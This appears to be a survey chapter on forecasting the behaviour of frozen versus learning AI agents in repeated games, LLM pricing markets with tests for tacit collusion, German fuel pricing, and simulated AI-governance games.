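Exploitability measures the size of this error from the opponent's side. Let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the average reward of an opponent that plays strategy $\sigma$ against a fixed policy $\pi$, and let $\sigma_0$ be the opponent's strategy before training. Then

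$$E(\pi;\sigma_0)=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-u(\sigma_0,\pi)$$

Researchers rarely know the maximum reward an opponent could earn against an agent, so they train an opponent and use its final reward as a lower bound. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. A small network is enough, because freezing Solly turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. The trained opponents earned about 1.0 a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones, so in this game training made Solly harder to exploit.

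The exploitability of Piche and colleagues' simplest agents can be calculated from a few payoffs. In Split No-Comm, an agent that always cooperates ignores history, so its opponent does best by demanding everything. A greedy opponent earns 141.7 a round this way. A cooperative opponent would earn 127.5 under the game's rules, so the exploitability is $141.7-127.5=14.2$. The table also includes the prisoner's dilemma and a Trust-and-Split agent that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

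| Fixed cooperative agent | Opponent's reward, cooperative | Opponent's reward, greedy | Opponent's gain | Fixed agent's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 141.7 | 14.2 | 59.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | 49.9 | 50.6 | 0.7 | 32.4 |

The last two columns differ greatly. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy opponent gains less than 1 extra point, while the cooperative agent loses almost two thirds of its reward. A frozen forecast can therefore be unsafe even when exploitability is low. The opponent has little to gain, but even a small gain is enough to drive training, and the other side's payoff can collapse as a result. Anyone forecasting the frozen agent's results should calculate its loss as well as the opponent's gain.

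Newer models have the same kind of weakness in simpler games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a one-shot game against an unnamed participant. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time, however large its own prize for Top is. But when that prize was eight times the basic one, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers. An opponent who knows this can always choose Right and earn at least 30% more on average than in equilibrium (at least $19.50 instead of $15 if the basic prize is $10). An external random-number tool helped the models follow a stated probability, but most remained exploitable.

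As Foster points out, copies of one model share a bias, so an opponent can learn it from one copy and use it against all the others. Agents in a simulation with a thousand copies of one frozen model would never discover this weakness, but if a thousand copies were deployed in a market, a single competitor that trains its own model could profit from every one of them.

### A fixed agent that resists

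GPT-OSS-120B did badly because of how it played, and a different frozen agent can do much better. Piche and colleagues trained some with Advantage Alignment, a rule that several of them had earlier helped to develop for small networks. It replaces the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts more distant rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum is positive if things have recently gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly. The rule thus rewards helping an opponent after good rounds and hurting it after bad ones.

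With the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent learns something close to tit-for-tat. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of $-0.5$ for the agent and $+1$ for the opponent, and that there has been only one earlier round. If the agent's advantage in that round was $+2$, the extra term is $0.5\times0.9\times1\times0.9\times2=0.81$. Adding this to $-0.5$ gives $+0.31$, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was $-2$, the total is $-1.31$, so training makes cooperation less likely.

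The agent also played against an older version of itself in half of its training games. The next table shows how much the learning rule matters. Its two middle rows give Qwen-2.5-7B's average rewards after training, from three runs each.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both players greedy | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
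| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Both players fully cooperative | 3.0 | 127.5 | 50.0 |

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them with the ordinary rule, which uses only the learner's own reward. The new opponents couldn't exploit the frozen agents and learned to cooperate, even though the same rule had ruined cooperation between two learners. They cooperated because that was the best response to these frozen agents. In Split No-Comm, an opponent of the same type as the frozen agent scored 109.8 points a round against it, while one that always demanded everything scored 86.5.

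A forecast built on such an agent could stay accurate for a long time, since opponents that learn would have no reason to leave the cooperative pattern. But such agents are hard to produce. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended at the greedy payoff in each splitting game, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

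The rule also uses the opponent's advantages during training. A laboratory that trains both players has access to them, but a company training against a competitor usually would not.

### Cooperation from a mixed set of opponents

Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing anyone else's rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent pursues its own reward, and changed only the mix of opponents. Their agents were small recurrent networks, far simpler than language models, that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1.

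Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple scripted opponent. The script consisted of five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it was facing. Agents trained this way ended up cooperating with one another. Weis and colleagues then studied the parts of the process separately to find out why.

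The agent first trained only against scripted opponents. The scripts varied so much that no single strategy did well against all of them, so the agent learned to infer its opponent's strategy from the first rounds and play the best response for the rest of the game. Its weights stayed fixed during each game, so it adapted through a kind of in-context learning that frozen language models may also have.

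Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the opponent just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the benefit. For example, suppose the extorting agent cooperates with probability 0.7 after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. The opponent loses 1 point now by cooperating but gains an expected $0.7\times2=1.4$ points in the next round, so a patient opponent always cooperates. The opponent then earns 0.4 points a round and the extorting agent earns 1.3, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. In one version of the experiment, the trained agent earned about 1.25.

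The adaptive agent was vulnerable precisely because it adapted. An agent that always defected would have given the newcomer nothing to extort.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other. If both follow the rule in the example, cooperation soon dies out and they earn nothing. But each faces an opponent that reciprocates 70% of cooperative moves, so each can earn more by cooperating more often. The agents moved towards cooperation, both within a game as they responded to each other and from one weight update to the next.

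When agents train on the full mix, the scripted opponents keep them adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion. Two agents that try to extort each other learn to cooperate.

Two further experiments support this account. Agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told them at the start who their opponent was, so they no longer had to infer it, and also when the scripted opponents were removed. In the second experiment, the pre-training data also changed for one of the two learning algorithms, which may have contributed to that result, but the other algorithm gave the same result without this change. The third step is the least reliable, because with the standard algorithm some pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate and later returned to defection.

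In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied agents that see the moves from several games in a row, and so can notice how their opponents' play changes as those opponents learn. These agents cooperated when they trained in a group that included ordinary learners, but defected when they trained only with one another. A forecaster who expected more sophisticated agents to cooperate more would have been wrong about the group with no ordinary learners.

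### Steering another agent's training

Language-model agents can similarly influence one another's training, which researchers call opponent shaping. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. When two copies each trained on their own reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round.

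They then made one copy a shaper. Its opponent still updated its weights after every 20-round game, but the shaper updated only after five games, on its total reward from all of them. The shaper could therefore benefit from giving up points in one game if this made the opponent more cooperative after its next update. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10.

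The opponent learned throughout, yet it did worse than a frozen agent that always defected, a strategy that guarantees at least 1 point a round. Retraining protects an agent from exploitation only if the other side can't predict and steer the retraining. A developer that trains on live interactions, as Cursor does, has some reason to worry about this, although results from a two-move game may not carry over to a programming tool.

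Shaping can help both sides too. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Pairs of ordinary learners usually settled on hunting hares and earned 1.30 each on average, while pairs with a shaper settled on hunting stags and earned 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered with a single word and no reasoning, so it isn't clear how easily anyone could steer a current model this way.

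### Why one correction can't repair the forecast

Even if frozen agents are usually too cooperative, a forecaster can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulation's results, because the right correction depends on how the agents will train. Suppose that two frozen agents average 2 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma. If their developers then train them as Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, the correction to this forecast is $-1$ with the ordinary rule and $+0.96$ with Advantage Alignment.

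Knowing the learning rule may not be enough to predict the outcome either. The eight Advantage Alignment runs in Split No-Comm had an average reward of 109.8, but two stayed at the greedy payoff of 82.5, so the other six must have averaged about 119. A forecast corrected to match the overall average would have been too high for two runs and too low for most of the rest. A better forecast would give two possible outcomes and their probabilities, though eight runs are too few to estimate the probabilities well.

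A single setting within a learning rule can also reverse the result. LOLA, a 2018 algorithm, updates an agent as if its opponent were about to take a certain number of learning steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in much simpler learners. Two players reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on how fast they learn and how much they value the future. Anyone who builds training into a forecast therefore has to specify these settings and the mix of opponents, and test several plausible versions.

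Training may also change very little. In social deduction games such as Werewolf, players with hidden roles try to identify or mislead one another through discussion and votes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained one player against fixed language models in six such games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Although fixed opponents should be the easiest to exploit, progress was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38. Because a player can lose after arguing well or win after arguing badly, the final result is weak evidence of which messages helped.

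Zhang and colleagues then rewarded agents for identifying hidden roles and for shifting other players' votes as intended, and trained all the players on one side together. In six-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. An adaptation horizon measured with the win-or-lose reward would have greatly overestimated how long adaptation would take if a developer used these better rewards.

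The agents trained for nine-player Werewolf also beat models they hadn't trained against, winning 72% of games against Kimi-K2.5 and 96% against Qwen3-4B. In this game, at least, training taught skills that worked against many opponents, unlike the rock-paper-scissors trick, which any opponent that checks the rules can defeat. But the opposing models were frozen in all of these tests, so the win rates apply only until another developer trains a model to beat these agents.

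## Frozen and learning agents compared in pricing markets

Researchers can calculate what two sellers would charge if they competed and what they would charge if one company owned both. These prices give fixed benchmarks for judging agents' behavior, whereas a win rate in Werewolf depends on who else is playing. Many studies use the same small market, so their results for frozen and learning agents can be compared on the same scale.

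### The market and its two benchmarks

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round, both choose a price at the same moment and then see both prices and their own sales and profit. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$ and its rival charges $p_j$, the firm's share of potential customers and its profit are

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}+1},\qquad \pi_i=(p_i-1)\,q_i$$

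The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that undercuts its rival wins some but not all of the rival's customers, because the products differ.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two benchmark prices from this formula. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. The price index places an average price $\bar p$ between them:

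$$\text{price index}=\frac{\bar p-1.473}{1.925-1.473}$$

The profit index scales average profit in the same way, with 0 at the competitive profit of 0.223 per firm and 1 at the monopoly profit of 0.337. The two indices can differ. If both firms charged 5, the price index would be 7.8, but the profit index would be negative because hardly anyone would buy.

A cartel keeps prices high by threatening to punish any firm that cuts its price, so high prices alone don't show that a cartel exists. If two firms both charge 1.925 and one cuts its price by 10%, its profit that round rises from 0.337 to 0.406, while its rival's falls to 0.237. In a cartel, the rival would respond with price cuts that cost the first firm more than it had gained. Without this threat, high prices have some other cause, and a new rule or competitor could affect them quite differently.

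### Q-learners and prompted models

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists put two learning programs in this market, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The programs used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price $p$ in every situation $s$, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. After earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates one entry:

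$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow 0.85\,Q(s,p)+0.15\Big[\pi+0.95\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Big]$$

For example, if the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.34 and the best entry for the new situation is 6.00, the updated entry is 5.16. The learner usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, less often as training goes on.

Without being told to cooperate, the Q-learners learned to charge well above the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment with runs of 2.5 million rounds and found a profit index of 0.86. When they forced one learner to cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first lost money overall. The learners also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were responding to any departure from the usual prices and not specifically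 to cheating.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024. Each agent could read a record of the last 100 rounds and its own notes, and within 300 rounds the agents were charging more than the competitive price. As Garra describes, prices were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a statement that lower prices usually increase sales.

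Fish and colleagues had only indirect evidence of punishment. An agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, but this also happens to some extent between two firms that each maximise only their current profit. Agents also charged more after the researchers replaced the agents' notes with text about avoiding a price war. This shows that an agent's notes about price wars affect its own price, but not that its rival would retaliate.

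### A forced price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu test for retaliation directly. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random seeds used to sample the models' answers. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for a single round, then let both markets continue. Because the two markets share their seeds, the agents should behave identically until the cut appears in their histories, and later differences come from the cut.

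Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1. In this market, a firm that maximizes only current profit would also typically follow 29% to 44% of the cut, because its most profitable price depends on its rival's. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this baseline and the forced cut doesn't pay over the following rounds.

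One test uses placebo agents that have no reason to punish, such as a model told that only the current round's profit counts. If a placebo sets prices and responds in the same way as the original agent, a concern for future profits can't explain the behaviour. Another test multiplies all prices and costs by ten, which is equivalent to changing the currency. The price index stays the same in any equilibrium, collusive or not, but it changes if sellers follow a habit such as "charge 0.50 more than cost".

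Tran and Yu checked that the test can detect punishment by running it on agents known to punish. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, responded by 1.72 when told to hold the monopoly price and retaliate against undercutting. They also compared pairs of copies without forcing a price cut. Models they ran on their own servers gave the same answers in both copies 94% to 98% of the time, compared with only 23% to 45% for models reached through OpenAI's API. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but doesn't bias them.

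### Most prompted models don't punish

With Tran and Yu's own prompt, six open-weight models reached average price indices between 0.26 and 2.02, and several looked like cartels. Qwen3-32B had an index of 0.96, close to the monopoly level, but this fell to 0.25 when prices were ten times larger. When told to ignore the future, the model still had an index of 0.90 and responded to a price cut about as much as before. Its high prices therefore depended on the numbers in the prompt and did not require a plan to punish anyone.

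The statistical evidence from the GPT-4 study was also easy to reproduce without punishment. Fish and colleagues estimated how strongly an agent's price followed its rival's previous price and found a coefficient of 0.10 with the prompt that led to higher prices. Tran and Yu got 0.21 from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, after telling it that future profits did not count.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. With high reasoning effort and the notes that Fish and colleagues had used, it matched a 10% price cut in full, with a response of 1.01 against a baseline of 0.37. The placebo version's response was only 0.45, close to its own baseline of 0.40. One agent wrote that it planned to match a cut in the next round, without undercutting, to preserve a stable price of $1.81. Even so, only two of eight GPT-5.2 markets settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive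 level.

The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. The open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate. The newest model in Tran and Yu's pricing test was GPT-5.2, which is a year old, so current models might retaliate more often.

### What a small model learned from three opponents

Before training, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, performed poorly as a seller. It charged about 7.40 on average, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival. Tran and Yu trained copies of it with group relative policy optimization, the method that Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy trained for 150 to 200 steps against one type of opponent. Tran and Yu then froze the trained agents, paired each with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut.

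One agent, trained against copies of itself, learned to charge 0.50 above cost, which is almost the competitive price. It kept this markup whatever its rival did, and still added only 0.50 when costs were ten times higher and the competitive markup was 4.73.

Another agent trained against a tit-for-tat opponent that copied the agent's previous price. The opponent matched any price cut one round later, so the agent learned to keep its price high. But the opponent never cut first, so the agent never had to learn how to respond to a cut.

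The third opponent, a cheater, charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The agent could stop this for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the cheater's price. Instead, the agent learned to match the cheater's cuts.

| Training opponent | Price index, paired with itself | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut, in rounds of competitive profit |
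| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The table shows the first training run, or seed, for each opponent. All three tit-for-tat seeds showed the same pattern, but the nine cheater seeds varied. Seven produced pairs that charged about 2.00, or twice their cost, and matched a 10% cut in full. The cut lost money in four of these pairs, though only narrowly in two, and made money in the other three. In the remaining two seeds, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

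At a price of 2.00, the threat of a matching cut only weakly deters a firm from undercutting its rival. A 10% cut gains the firm 0.395 of a round's competitive profit, and it loses 0.434 in the next round if the rival matches. If the agents then keep taking turns at the lower price, cutting loses money only for a firm that values next round's profit at more than 91% of this round's. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money.

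The price war would have earned the agents 5% more than matching over the 16 rounds of a training game. They failed to learn it because they rarely tried it. Each of the nine seeds started a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat, so there were very few wars to reward. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained on the result, all four seeds learned to start wars, though three did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced a war. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

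If the frozen model hardly ever tries the best response, a developer's retraining may therefore not lead to it, even when the reward favours it. A simulation with a short training stage could miss a strategy that a developer with a larger budget would find.

### Same price, different forecast

Agents trained against tit-for-tat and agents trained against the cheater charge the same price and earn the same profit when each type is paired with itself. A frozen simulation could match today's prices perfectly with either pair, so a researcher couldn't tell from those prices which pair was right.

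Suppose a new entrant takes over one of the two firms and charges 1.60 instead of 2.00 from then on. The entrant earns 28% more than the previous owner if the other firm keeps charging 2.00, as a tit-for-tat-trained agent would if it went on ignoring cuts, but 18% less if the other firm matches the cut and stays there. The other firm's customers pay 2.00 in the first simulation and 1.60 in the second. A rule that prevented firms from seeing each other's prices would remove the threat of matching, which exists only in the second simulation.

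Tran and Yu found the same contrast when they put one agent of each type in a single market. Both agents charged 2.00. When the tit-for-tat-trained agent cut its price, its rival matched the cut, and the agent that cut first lost 0.49 of a round's competitive profit. The cheater-trained agent gained 0.40 from the same cut because its rival did not respond.

An agent's responses to price cuts can also change while its prices stay the same, so a regulator watching only prices would miss the change. Tran and Yu trained the first cheater-trained agent for another 50 steps against copies of itself. It still charged 2.00 and matched a cut at first, but its response now faded over the following rounds. A 10% cut that used to lose 0.18 now gained 0.08.

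Garra tested a new entrant and two interventions on frozen agents. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and used the two prompts from the GPT-4 study. The entrant was a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level. One intervention was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, and the other was a hidden penalty for overcharging that reduced the profits agents saw.

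| Price index | Prompt that stresses profitability | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| New entrant | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty appears very effective with the first prompt and useless with the second, where prices were already below the competitive level. Changing the prompt lowered the index by 0.74, more than the penalty did, and a developer whose profits fell could rewrite the prompt within days. Each cell had only seven runs. The entrant also set its prices at random, so it could not learn from its rivals. A real entrant might learn to earn more by raising its price to theirs.

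### Keeping the same competitor

Most of these experiments keep the same two sellers together throughout. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether this matters in a randomised trial with a preregistered main analysis. Agents in one group kept the same competitor throughout training, while the program reshuffled the other group's pairs after every episode. The researchers also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could send messages.

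Keeping the same competitor raised the average profit index over training by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all 20 paired comparisons. For comparison, sellers that choose prices at random have a profit index of 0.38 in this set-up.

Each agent contained a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but a Q-learning table set the price, so this is not a result about trained language models. The price the table ranked highest led by at least 16.5 points in the score that determined the choice. The language model could shift the difference between two prices' scores by at most 11 points, too little to overturn that lead. Agents with only a table gave the same result in all 25 further blocks of runs, and training the language model alone produced no clear effect.

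Keeping the same competitor raised prices even when agents could neither see their rival's prices nor send messages. They had no way to respond to a price cut in that condition, so the rise did not require punishment. At the end of training, keeping the same competitor still raised the profit index by 0.52 when rival prices were hidden, but made no clear difference when they were visible. Arslan and colleagues had not registered this breakdown in advance. Their tentative explanation is that when one of two permanent competitors tries a high price, the other earns more from whatever it is charging, so the estimates in both agents' tables rise together. About half of the predictions they derived from this idea were right in direction.

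They also tested untrained language models, which saw their own history in the prompt. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the effect in all 16 blocks when the prompt left out the rival's price, but inconsistently when the prompt included it. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices with either kind of pairing and showed no effect. Some frozen models can therefore reproduce part of the effect through their context. But a platform could not use frozen trained tables to find out how reshuffling sellers would affect prices, because the tables could not learn from the new pairings.

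### A language model against frozen and learning rivals

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, compared a frozen opponent with one that was still learning. They trained Q-learners against each other until every preferred price had stayed unchanged for 100,000 rounds. They then paired these Q-learners with a frozen language model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They froze the Q-learner's table too in ten runs and let it keep updating in another ten.

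A market counted as settled once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Two copies of the language model settled after 195 rounds on average, with prices 22% above the competitive level. When the model was paired with a Q-learner, the market did not settle within 1,000 rounds, whether the Q-learner was frozen or still learning.

Learning did affect the price. In round 1,000, the lower of the two sellers' prices averaged 1.51 with the frozen Q-learner and 1.58 with the learning one, or 2% and 8% above the competitive price. The standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A forecaster could have used the frozen opponent to predict whether the market would settle, but their price forecast would have been off by about 5%.

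Keppo and colleagues argue that Q-learners can't interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. Another possible reason is that 1,000 rounds is very little time for a Q-learner. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) measured how long standard learning algorithms take to settle in a harsher market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits usually needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At one price change a minute, that is between ten weeks and 19 years.

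A frozen language model can exploit such slow learners. Over 2,000 rounds against each of four algorithms, one language-model agent earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The reverse happened to GPT-OSS-120B, which a trained Qwen model learned to exploit. A faster algorithm, which used the rival's visible price to calculate what every other price would have earned, earned 71% of the combined profit against another language-model agent over 300 rounds. Which side wins depends on how fast the learner is and how long the market runs.

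Learning also doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has not tried much, kept their prices close to the highest allowed.

### Different interfaces and different models

Bichler and colleagues also found that the same kind of language model can produce high or competitive prices depending on how a developer connects it to the market. In one set-up, the model received the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in the winner-takes-all market. In another set-up, the model received a summary of its own results and chose the probabilities the program used to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Two of these agents soon drove prices down to about the competitive level.

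Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time and found that hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. Having agents choose probabilities instead of a single price mattered much less. Researchers who shorten agents' histories to save money could therefore make a high-price market competitive without changing the model's weights.

Real sellers will also use different models from one another. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market of four firms run by cheap models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each model allowed. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The average profit index was 0.79 in markets with only Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 with only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.24 with only a DeepSeek model. It was −0.15 with only GPT-5 nano, because its prices drifted so high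 that customers stopped buying. When each firm used a different model, the index was 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the four single-model markets.

Mixing models did not always help customers, however. A market with two Gemini and two Claude firms reached 0.92, higher than either model alone. Averaging the forecasts for each model alone is therefore not a reliable way to forecast a mixed market.

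Little retaliation supported these high prices. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini agents did so only 22% of the time and Claude agents only 18%. According to Lee, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while three rivals hold the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. A seller that trained on its own profits could learn to undercut its rivals and keep much of the gain.

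The Gemini markets show even more clearly what frozen agents can miss. In 4 of 20 runs, all four firms stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to start with, and earned less than half the competitive profit. Under Lee's demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much that round by charging 1.75. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. Retraining on profits would reward a seller for lowering its price.

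### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence on timing comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). As Lee notes, profit margins in local markets with two stations rose only after both stations had adopted the software. The increase began about a year after the second station adopted it.

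The delay before margins rose suggests that something had to adapt, because software with a finished strategy for keeping prices high should have raised margins almost immediately. The algorithms may have learned to avoid undercutting each other, but managers adjusting the settings or a supplier updating the program could also have caused a delay. Assad and colleagues also had to infer adoption dates from sudden changes in pricing patterns, because the stations did not disclose what software they used or when they adopted it.

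Simple Q-learning on live prices is an unlikely explanation. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make 3,650 changes in a year, while Tran and Yu's Q-learners trained for 2.5 million rounds. If the software did learn, it must have learned much faster, pooled data from many stations, or trained on past or simulated prices.

A simulation fitted to the first months after adoption and then frozen would have predicted no effect on margins, which would have been correct for most of a year. The adaptation horizon could be much shorter for language-model sellers, because they can change their prices within a few hundred rounds without retraining.

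## Simulated AI developers and how real developers adapt

A simulation of a petrol market mainly has to get the prices right, because a station sells the same fuel before and after it adopts pricing software. An AI developer can also change what it sells, which most simulations of AI governance leave out. They assign language models the roles of developers, regulators, users or journalists and give each two options.

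### Trusting, complying and enforcing

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a game with three roles. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts and enforcement costs 0.5. The researchers varied $r$, the regulator's reward for catching a violation.

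| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Is lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates | Enforces | 0.8 or −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + r |
| Violates | Is lenient | 0.8 or −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

Unsafe AI is worth 0.8 to the user in a mild version of the game and −0.4 in a harmful one. If the user does not adopt the AI, nobody earns anything, but the developer and regulator still pay for any compliance or enforcement.

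Violating saves the developer 0.5 but brings a penalty of 1.5 if the regulator enforces, so complying is better when the chance of enforcement is above one third. The regulator gains from enforcing only if violations are common enough, which for $r=2$ means more than one third of the time. With $r$ below 1, the regulator never gains from enforcing, and a developer that knows this will violate.

Evolutionary game theory models populations in which individuals copy those with higher payoffs. In this game, it usually predicts that users adopt the AI, developers break the rules and regulators are lenient. GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt, its regulators often enforced the rules, and its developers sometimes complied and sometimes didn't. In the mild version with an enforcement cost of 5, refusing was a mistake, since adopting yields at least 0.8 and refusing yields nothing. Buscemi and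 colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was influenced by both the payoffs and material about public distrust of AI in its training data, but they did not test this.

They then let users see the regulator's reputation and adopt only if it enforces. When enforcement is cheap, this gives the regulator a strong reason to enforce, because leniency now earns it nothing. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and more compliant whether enforcement was cheap or expensive, while Mistral's agents settled on no trust, no compliance and no enforcement in both cases. The theoretical prediction matches GPT-4o's results when enforcement is cheap and Mistral's when it is expensive. A government that used either model to decide whether to publish regulators' records could therefore get the wrong answer, depending on its enforcement costs.

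The results still differed when the agents played ten rounds. The developers and regulators simulated by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents fell at first and then recovered.

### Journalists as a fourth player

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a commentator who advises users. The commentator can pay to investigate or can guess, and a guess is wrong half the time. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

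$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain from being right}+\text{loss from being wrong}) > \text{cost of investigating}$$

In the evolutionary version, honest reporting about developers could replace enforcement. Users followed the reports, developers complied to keep their customers, and regulators stopped spending money on checks. When the honest reporting was about regulators instead, enforcement was still necessary.

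GPT-4o and Mistral Large partly matched the theory's predictions. Their commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, developers under investigation mostly complied, and regulators were lenient. But when the commentators investigated regulators instead, the regulators still mostly failed to enforce, contrary to the theory.

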